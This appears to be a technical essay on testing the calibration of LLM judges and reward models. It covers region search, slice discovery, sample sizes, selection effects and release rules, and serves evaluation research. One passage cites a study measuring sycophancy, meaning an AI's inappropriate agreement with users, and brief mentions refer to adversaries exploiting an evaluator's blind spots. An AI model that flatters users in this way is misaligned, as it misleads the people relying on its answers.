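A tester can measure the calibration gap in a category only after somebody has thought of the category. People who test LLM judges know to check position and length, but Wang and colleagues learned of KataGo's trouble with rings only when their attacker exploited it. Checking every category isn't practical, because twenty yes-or-no properties define more than a million combinations, and most would contain no test inputs.

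A tester can instead start from the errors, by collecting inputs with known outcomes and searching for groups of similar inputs on which the estimates are too high. Researchers have looked for ordinary mistakes this way for several years, and a method from May 2026 applies the idea to calibration.

### A calibration gap for every input

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the calibration gap as a quantity that varies from input to input, which they call the miscalibration field. With overestimation as positive, the field at an input x with estimate s(x) is

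$$g(x) = s(x) - P(Y = 1 \mid X = x).$$

In the earlier example, where 1,000 inputs all score 0.80, the field is +0.36 for each rare input and −0.04 for each ordinary one. A reliability diagram averages the field over all inputs with the same estimate, so it shows a gap of zero.

Nobody can observe the field directly, because most inputs have only one recorded outcome. The tester has to average the differences between estimates and outcomes over similar inputs, and the hard part is deciding which inputs count as similar.

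### Learning which inputs belong together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar let a small neural network decide. The search has four steps:

1. Subtract each input's outcome from its estimate.
2. Use the network to turn each input into a point in a new space. For a language model, the network starts from the numbers in the model's last layer.
3. Estimate the gap at each point by averaging the differences of nearby points.
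4. Adjust the network so that these local averages move further from zero, and repeat from step 2.

If φ(x) is the point for input x, the local average is

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,(s_i - y_i)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}, \qquad K(x, x_i) = e^{-\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2 / \sigma^2}.$$

The weight K is 1 for an input at the same point, 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at twice that distance.

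Step 4 maximises the mean of ĝ(x)² over the training inputs. Suppose half the inputs have a true gap of +0.2 and the other half −0.2. If the network mixes the two halves, the gaps cancel and the objective is about 0. If it separates them, every local average is about +0.2 or −0.2 and the objective rises to about 0.04.

This objective has a useless solution, in which the network moves the inputs so far apart that each is its own neighbourhood. If an evaluator correctly gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, each difference is +0.5 or −0.5, so under this solution the objective would be 0.25 even though the true gap is zero everywhere. To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add up the weights around each input and penalise the network when the total is below 20. At that total, the standard error of a local average is at most about 11 percentage points.

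The width σ and the strength of the penalty also affect the result. To choose them, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar subtract the estimated gaps from the estimates on separate validation data and pick the settings that give the lowest Brier score.

### Tests with known errors

One test of the search used 10,000 artificial inputs in three clusters. The estimates were right in the first cluster, too high in the second and too low in the third. For example, an estimate of 0.5 corresponded to a true chance of 50% in the first cluster, 27% in the second and 73% in the third. These errors largely cancelled, so the curve on the overall reliability diagram was close to the diagonal. The search had no information about the clusters, but the gaps it predicted between estimate and true chance had a correlation of 0.95 with the true gaps on new inputs.

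In a harder test, the error rose and fell in waves across the input space. The search still recovered it well unless the waves were both weak and closely spaced. Choosing the settings by Brier score usually worked almost as well as the best possible choice, with a median loss in correlation of 0.008. But in two of the five tests with the weakest errors, it lowered the correlation by 0.41 and 0.56. A search can therefore miss a small error that better settings would have revealed.

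### Twelve language models on four benchmarks

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then examined twelve language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, none of which had received the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. On MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and the medical exam collection MedMCQA, the estimate was the probability the model gave its chosen answer. On HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences, it was the model's estimated probability that people preferred the first of two answers.

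For each of the 48 pairs of model and benchmark, the search marked one region of test inputs where the estimated gap was above +5 points and another where it was below −5 points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar computed the calibration error in each region, using a version of ECE without bins, and subtracted the error of the whole test set from the larger of the two. The difference was at least 0.06 in 18 pairs.

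| Benchmark | Models with an excess of at least 0.06 | Largest excess (95% interval) | Model | Share of test inputs in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 0.132 (0.116–0.148) | Qwen3-8B | 36% |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 0.124 (0.113–0.136) | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 0.084 (0.075–0.095) | Llama-3.2-1B | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 0.110 (0.069–0.148) | Gemma-3-1B | 0.7% |

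The other 30 pairs had a smaller excess or none. For the six Qwen and Gemma models on MedMCQA, the excess was at most 0.004. A model with a small excess can still be poorly calibrated. Some models were about equally overconfident on everything, an error that an ordinary reliability diagram already shows.

Most of the regions were large. The paper reports that they contained an average of 41% of the test inputs across these 18 pairs, but the shares it lists for the individual pairs average about 26%. The smallest region, in the table's last row, contains only about eight questions, so it is weak evidence.

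On HH-RLHF, the search found regions that Qwen3-8B overestimated and others that it underestimated. The benchmark's own division into helpfulness and harmlessness didn't reveal them. Because the order of the answers was random, both kinds of region could come from a single bias, such as the preference for longer answers that is common in LLM judges.

A search for large gaps will tend to find some, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the whole search 20 times for six of the pairs, each time after shuffling the outcomes in the training and validation data. They then measured the excess on the real test outcomes. The real search found a larger excess than the shuffled searches in all six pairs. In three pairs, the shuffled searches found essentially no excess, but for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF their average excess was 0.063, compared with 0.135 for the real search.

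An excess of 0.06 is therefore not enough on its own to show that a search has found a real pattern. But chance may not explain all of the 0.063. Shuffling the outcomes doesn't change the estimates, so the search can still separate high estimates from low ones, and calibration may differ between them. Comparison with shuffled outcomes is better evidence than a fixed threshold, but 42 of the 48 pairs have no such comparison.

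### Correcting each region separately

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also use the estimated gaps to correct the value estimates. Subtracting the gaps could produce estimates below 0 or above 1, so they multiply an overestimate by 1 − tanh(αĝ), which is always between 0 and 1, and move underestimates towards 1 in the same way. They choose α using the validation data.

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which use only the score, improved calibration over the whole test set. Their effect within the discovered regions was less consistent, and they often worsened estimates that had been good. The local correction reduced the error in both overestimated and underestimated regions without harming the rest. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was larger when the estimated gaps varied more between inputs.

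This comparison favours the local correction, because the same estimated gaps define both the regions and the correction. Multicalibration would be a stronger baseline, since it also uses information about the input, but the experiment didn't include it.

An earlier paper, *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found that models with almost no overall calibration error can be badly calibrated along a particular feature of the data, and that standard corrections may not remove this error. Its approach requires someone to choose the feature. The 2026 search doesn't, but the regions it finds have no names. On MMLU-Pro, the regions for Qwen3-8B mixed questions from different subjects, so a list of subjects wouldn't describe them.

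### Slice discovery

Slice discovery is an older family of methods that search for groups of similar inputs, called slices, on which a model makes unusually many mistakes. A typical method converts the inputs to embeddings, clusters them taking the model's errors into account, and has a person or language model describe what the inputs in each of the worst clusters have in common.

The first methods were for image classifiers. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) list five methods from 2019 to 2022 and add their own, PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot places each image on a two-dimensional map, adds the classifier's confidence as a third coordinate, and clusters the resulting points. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. *Domino* (2022), one of the five, uses embeddings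 from a network trained on both images and text, which also helps it describe the clusters in words.

A category can have a high error rate without being overestimated. Suppose a model gives each answer in one category 50% confidence and is right 50% of the time, and gives each answer in another 95% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Slice discovery would report the first category because the model makes more mistakes there, even though it is perfectly calibrated. A search for calibration gaps would report the second, where the model's confidence is 15 points too high.

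By 2023, researchers were also applying slice discovery to language models, and similar searches now cover the evaluators that score them. *ProbeLLM* (2026) clusters the failures of twelve language models using embeddings of both the question and the wrong answer. A language model then compares some failures from each cluster with similar questions that the tested model got right, and describes the cluster. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible biases from only 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model, all more specific than a preference for length or confidence. Training on data built to counter such biases improved three reward models on two separate benchmarks, which is some evidence that the biases were real.

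Asking a language model what a set of errors has in common can work better than clustering them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested four methods on school mathematics problems and exam questions whose topic labels already showed where several language models failed most. A language model rated how well each method's descriptions matched these topics, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common averaged between 2.2 and 4.5, depending on the test. IntegrAI, a clustering method from 2023, never averaged more than 3.25. Another clustering method did about as well as GPT-4o at its best but fell as low as 1.7. The tested models are now old, and the ratings don't penalise a method for also describing patterns that don't exist.

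It is also hard to say how many separate faults a list of slices represents. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that there is no ground truth for slices and no standard way to evaluate methods for finding them. In its experiments, training a model on 20 images from one slice also improved performance on slices that shared a property with it, so several slices may have a single cause.

### Half of the descriptions were right

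Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw the right conclusion from a slice. They showed 15 students sets of 20 photographs from slices found by Domino or PlaneSpot, or a random selection of photographs in which a model had failed to detect an object. The students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than for that object in general.

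| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% (70 of 136) |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Another 44 descriptions matched too few photographs to check. The photographs used for checking also came from the collection the algorithms had searched, and could include members of the slice, so independent data might have confirmed fewer descriptions.

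For slices from Domino or PlaneSpot, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall (60% compared with 61%). Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

Plumb and colleagues explain how a coherent slice can mislead. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of photographs of zebras with people. An algorithm that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. Everyone who sees this slice will agree that it shows zebras with people, and may conclude that the classifier always fails on such photographs.

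### Why a discovered category needs new data

Even a search that keeps the successes can flag categories that aren't really overestimated, for the same reason that the highest of several Atari estimates is usually too high. Suppose an evaluator gives every input an 80% chance of success, and the true success rate is 80% in each of 100 categories. A tester draws 25 inputs from each category and picks the one with the largest calibration gap. That gap will average about 22 points, although the true gap is zero. If the tester then draws 25 new inputs from the chosen category, the gap on those inputs will average zero.

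The new sample is a fair test because it wasn't used to choose the category. To keep it independent, the tester should write down the category's description before looking at any new outcomes, then include every new input that fits it, whether or not the evaluator was right. If a region has no description, as with those of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the tester can freeze the trained network and use it to assign the new inputs to regions.

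In their own experiments, they measured the excess on test inputs that the search hadn't used, but they chose the worse of the two regions after seeing those results. They computed their 95% intervals as if the regions were fixed, which leaves out the uncertainty from the search. The test inputs came from the same benchmark as the other inputs, so the results don't show that the regions would persist with questions from other sources.

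*BiasScope* (2026) searches for unlisted biases in LLM judges. In its discovery phase, a second language model reads the judge's explanations of its own mistakes and proposes biases. A separate validation phase tests each proposed bias and adds it to the list only if it has a significant effect.

The search should also use data that the evaluator was not trained on. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that a neural network often fits its training data almost perfectly, so its few mistakes there are a poor guide to how it will handle new inputs.

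### Categories that the data don't contain

All these methods search inputs that have already been collected and labelled with outcomes. Stringham and colleagues note that if the collection has no examples of a category, no search of it can discover that the system overestimates that category. A new sample from the same source won't help, because the category will be missing there too.

Very rare categories are nearly as hard to find. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train their network on batches of 1,024 inputs and penalise neighbourhoods with a total weight below 20, or about 2% of a batch. Wu estimated that KataGo's presumed shortcut for judging groups works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. A batch from such games would therefore contain about one position where the shortcut fails, and the penalty would push the network to average it with ordinary positions. Removing the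 penalty wouldn't help, because one outcome isn't enough to tell a large gap from bad luck.

This is a serious limitation because estimates are often worst on rare inputs. In 2023, Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues found that classifiers are less accurate and more overconfident on inputs unlike most of the data.

Finding overestimated categories that no one has listed requires new inputs, which a trained opponent can supply in a game. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) similarly trains one model to write questions about images that another model answers wrongly. This method found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and they involved eleven skills that the other methods hadn't tested. A separate model judges the answers, so the method misses a failure if the judge makes the same mistake as the model under test.

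## Designing a calibration test before release

Before releasing a learned evaluator, or a system that relies on one, developers can test its calibration category by category. Consistency checks can catch some faults without any outcome data, but measuring calibration takes six steps:

1. Fix the target outcome, because every calibration gap depends on it.
2. List the input categories before seeing results, so that the results can't influence the list.
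3. Sample within each category, because random traffic contains too few rare inputs.
4. Estimate each gap with an interval, to separate real errors from chance.
5. Test the outputs that the system itself selects, because they differ from random ones.
6. Apply a release rule chosen in advance, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

### A health score calibrated for the wrong outcome

A mistake in the first step can make the rest of the test misleading. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The software scores patients from their insurance claims in the previous year, without using race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the care program, and doctors were prompted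 to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared the scores a health-care program gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. The program was trained to predict medical costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

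| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average annual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because of unequal access to care. The difference is $1,801 per year on average among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates Black patients' need. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

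Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors in the same way, changing only the outcome they predicted. Among patients not used in training, the highest-scoring 3% were 14.1% Black when the predictor was trained on total cost, 21.0% when it was trained on avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was trained on the number of active chronic conditions. The group chosen by predicted chronic conditions accounted for 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the group chosen by predicted total cost, but for only 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5%.

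The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a new outcome that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as White patients by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

A test against cost couldn't have revealed the fault, however many patients it included and however finely it divided them. The error has two parts:

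$$\text{estimate} - \text{target} = (\text{estimate} - \text{proxy}) + (\text{proxy} - \text{target}).$$

Testing against the proxy measures only the first part, and the fault here was in the second. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost-based score for the same reason.

Choosing cost made some sense, since care programmes exist partly to save money. Statistics can't determine which outcome a program should serve, so its developers have to choose one and measure it directly, at least for a sample. The sample can be fairly small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to determine which of three outcomes led to the least bias.

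If a reward model is meant to estimate whether answers are true, someone has to fact-check a sample from every category. If the target is the chance that a language model will solve a problem, the rollouts should come from the model that developers plan to release.

### Choosing categories before seeing the results

The list of test categories should include known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and the kinds of input where an overestimate would do the most damage. It should also include variants of earlier faults, such as rings of sizes that KataGo's repairs didn't cover, and any new categories that a search has found.

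The source of an answer can be a category too. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked its LLM judge on the same number of items from each of nine models, so that the models with the most borderline answers wouldn't dominate the check.

Each category needs a written rule that a person can apply without knowing the outcome. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) recommends that independent evaluators preregister their tests, which means documenting a test and agreeing on its design before running it.

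### How many cases each category needs

For a success rate p, the number of independent cases that gives a 95% interval of plus or minus m is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

Estimating a proportion near 0.8 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes 246 cases per category. A proportion near 0.5 takes 385. If a category makes up 1% of traffic, a tester would have to draw about 24,600 random inputs to get 246 cases from it. Stratified sampling, which draws a fixed number from each category, would need only 9,840 cases to cover 40 categories. The tester can still estimate the overall calibration gap by weighting each category's gap by its share of traffic.

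The calibration gap is the average of the differences between estimate and outcome, so its interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{\text{SD}(d)}{\sqrt n}, \qquad d_i = s_i - y_i.$$

If the evaluator outputs 0.80 for every case and 80% succeed, this again gives plus or minus 5 points at 246 cases.

The formula assumes the cases are independent, but answers to the same prompt often succeed or fail together. Suppose the 246 cases are six answers to each of 41 prompts, and outcomes for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The cases then carry about as much information as 246/(1 + 5 × 0.5) = 70 independent cases, and the interval widens to about 9 points either way.

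An average gap near zero can hide errors at particular scores. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* therefore defines the bias in a category as the largest gap in any band of confidence. Testers who want 5-point intervals in each of ten bands need roughly ten times as many cases, so a few wide bands are often more practical.

Human labels are usually the main expense. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 person-hours to label feedback that five language models had written on faulty student programs. Their counts add up to 5,062 pieces, so each took about 2.4 minutes. At that rate, labelling 9,840 cases would take about 390 hours.

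Prediction-powered inference, which the International Network suggests evaluators consider, can reduce the number of human labels a test needs. An automated grader marks a large number of cases, and people label a small random sample of them to measure the grader's average error, which the tester then subtracts from the grader's result. If the grader disagrees with people on 5% of cases, about 77 human labels give the same 5-point interval as 246 would without the grader. Each category needs its own human-labeled sample, because the grader's error may differ between categories.

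### No failures in 300 cases

If each case fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for q of about 3/n. A tester who finds no failures in 300 cases therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, compared an LLM grader's labels with those of human annotators. The grader identified all 131 responses that most annotators had marked as inappropriate agreement with the user, though its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%. It also wrongly flagged 24 of the 168 other responses. As a result, its estimate of the rate of inappropriate agreement was 52%, 8 points above the human majority's 44%, even though it had missed no cases in this sample.

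### Sampling by the evaluator's own score

Testers often draw equal numbers of cases from each level of the evaluator's score. This measures calibration at rare scores well, but it distorts some other statistics, such as overall accuracy. Suppose a judge marks 95% of answers correct and is right on 90% of those, and marks the other 5% incorrect and is right on 80% of those. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%, but its accuracy on a sample split equally between the two verdicts would be about 85%.

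| Measure | Random sample | Equal numbers from each mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked correct that are correct | 90% | 90% |
| Answers marked incorrect that are incorrect | 80% | 80% |
| Share of wrong answers that the judge catches | 30% | 89% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.39 | 0.70 |

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both columns show the same judge with the same calibration at each mark, but it seems to catch three times as many of the wrong answers in the balanced sample.

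Some test responses in *The As-If Machine* (2026) were chosen by the language model's own label, which can inflate agreement. The paper handles this well by warning readers and also reporting results for 100 responses drawn at random. Agreement was lower in this sample, with a κ of 0.71 for one human rater and 0.66 for the other. Each rater found only 9 to 13 positive cases in it, so the 95% intervals were wide, from 0.39 to 0.93 and from 0.39 to 0.86.

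A random sample can also mislead if most answers are good. The judges that Jain and colleagues tested typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, which concealed the problem. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of valid feedback and rejected exactly 25% of invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time on this feedback and overestimate the valid share by only 2 points. In a category where half the feedback is invalid, the same judge would report that 85.5% was valid, an overestimate of more than 35 points.

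### Forty categories and two false alarms

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags one calibrated category in twenty on average, so testing 40 calibrated categories produces an average of two false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of categories, so each test uses a level of 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it makes real errors harder to detect. Suppose an evaluator outputs 0.80 throughout, and the tester has 246 cases per category. The correction raises the observed gap needed to flag a category from 5 points to 8.2 points. The chance of detecting a true overestimate of 8 points falls from about 85% to 47%, and raising it back to 85% would take about 485 cases per category.

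Retesting often requires fewer cases. The tester flags categories with a gap significant at the 5% level, draws 246 new cases from each, and keeps only those that again show a significant gap in the same direction. The expected number of false alarms after retesting is 40 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.05, the same as with Bonferroni, but the chance of detecting the 8-point error is about 73%. The two false alarms expected in the first round add about 500 cases to the original 9,840, and each real error flagged adds another 246.

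### Testing the outputs that the system selects

Suppose a language model's ordinary answers score 0.80 and succeed 80% of the time, but 5% of its answers belong to a category that scores 0.95 and succeeds only 40% of the time. A program samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers sampled | Winners from the overrated category | Average estimate | Success rate | Calibration gap |
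|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80.8% | 78.0% | +3 points |
| 4 | 19% | 82.8% | 72.6% | +10 points |
| 16 | 56% | 88.4% | 57.6% | +31 points |
| 64 | 96% | 94.4% | 41.5% | +53 points |

A test on 246 random answers would probably miss the 3-point gap, since its interval extends about 5 points either way. It would include only about twelve answers that scored 0.95, but nearly all answers selected as the best of 64 have that score. Selected outputs therefore need their own sample, labels and intervals, because pooling them with random outputs would again hide the problem.

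Testers should plot both the calibration gap and the actual success rate against the strength of selection. They can measure that strength by n, on a logarithmic scale, for a program that keeps the best of n answers, by the number of positions searched for a game program, and by the KL divergence from the original model for a model in training. If the gap widens while success still improves, selection remains useful but the estimates are no longer reliable as probabilities. If success falls, the system is selecting too strongly.

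The plot should extend beyond the planned setting, because a developer may later sample more answers or search for longer. A separate curve for each category's share of the selected outputs helps locate the cause. In the table's example, the curves would show the overrated category growing from 5% to 96% of the selected outputs.

For best-of-n sampling, one labelled pool can provide the whole plot. If a prompt has N answers with different scores, and k is an answer's rank counting from the lowest score, that answer has the highest score in a random subset of n with probability

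$$\binom{k-1}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

Weighting the labelled answers by these probabilities gives the average estimate and success rate for every n up to N. Training needs new samples at each stage, because training changes which answers the model writes.

### Worst category, weighted average or abstention

A worst-category rule blocks release if the gap in any category is too large. This protects against changes in the mix of inputs. If every input belongs to exactly one category, the overall gap is a weighted average of the category gaps, so it can't exceed the largest one, whatever the mix. The protection fails if the inputs within a category change, for example because an opponent finds the ones where the estimates are worst.

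The rule works better if it requires the upper end of every category's 95% interval, rather than the observed gap, to be below the limit. A category whose true gap is at the limit then passes only 2.5% of the time. This version needs no Bonferroni correction to prevent a bad release, because one bad category is enough to block it. Applying the rule to the observed gaps would be too crude, because with 40 calibrated categories and 246 cases in each, the largest observed gap averages 5.5 points, and a 5-point limit would block release 64% of the time.

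The test needs enough data to pass calibrated evaluators reliably. With 246 cases per category and a limit of 5 points, a calibrated category would pass only half the time. To give a fully calibrated evaluator a 95% chance of passing in all 40 categories, testers need about 1,600 cases per category, or about 400 if they raise the limit to 10 points.

A weighted average uses the data more efficiently. Testers can estimate the total harm by multiplying each category's absolute gap by its share of expected use and by how serious an error there would be, then adding the results. A trivial category then can't block the release of a useful product. This is a sensible way to choose between two candidate evaluators. As a release rule, however, it depends on a forecast of how people will use the system, and testers can end up approving an evaluator that is badly wrong about something rare. In the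 earlier example with gaps of −4 and +36 points, the average absolute gap is only 7.2 points when rare inputs make up 10% of use.

Under an abstention rule, the evaluator gives no estimate in untested categories, and a person or a slower check takes over. Developers can then release a partly tested system without claiming to know how it behaves in those categories. But the system needs a way to detect inputs from untested categories, and that detector must be tested too. The rule also gives no protection in a category that nobody has thought of. If a program is choosing between options, leaving out those without an estimate may exclude the best one.

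The rules work best together. Developers can set a limit for each category according to the harm an overestimate would do, require the upper end of the interval to be below that limit, and abstain where they have too few cases to tell. They can then use the weighted average to choose between the evaluators that pass.

### What evaluators published in 2025 and 2026

The International Network's July 2026 guidance calls for evaluators to validate LLM judges against human judgements on a "representative sample" and to check graders for bias and calibration. It also recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But it doesn't call for validation in each category or set a pass mark. A representative sample of 400 cases would contain about four from a category that makes up 1% of the total.

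*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* reports that the US standards agency NIST published a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. A separate NIST publication uses 22 language models to demonstrate statistical models that measure the uncertainty in benchmark results. These statistical models address uncertainty in the performance of the systems under test, not a grader's error in a particular category.

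*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model for assessing automated graders, whose biases may depend on the type of response, the subject and the scoring method. The institute's *HiBayES* models evaluation results that fall into nested groups. Such models can make estimates for small categories more precise by using data from similar categories. They also pull estimates for unusual categories towards the average, so a release test should report the unadjusted gaps too.

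RAND, a US research organisation, compared automated graders with experts and found average absolute errors of 9 to 25 percentage points.

Some papers now break down their validation results. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) reports how often humans agreed with its judge on each dataset and at each score level. Agreement was lower on two of the datasets. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) had people check 80 answers from each of five datasets and compared the grader's accuracy on answers by two language models, one of which was the grader itself. Agreement was high throughout. But at a success rate of 80%, 80 independent cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 9 percentage points either way, and the 15 items per model in the study of scientific laws would give about 20.

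Much less of the evidence comes from developers, though FuturixAI, for example, has reported results for its own evaluator on hard problems. The official guidance and academic studies don't show how the largest AI companies validate their graders by category, or how large a gap would lead them to delay a release.
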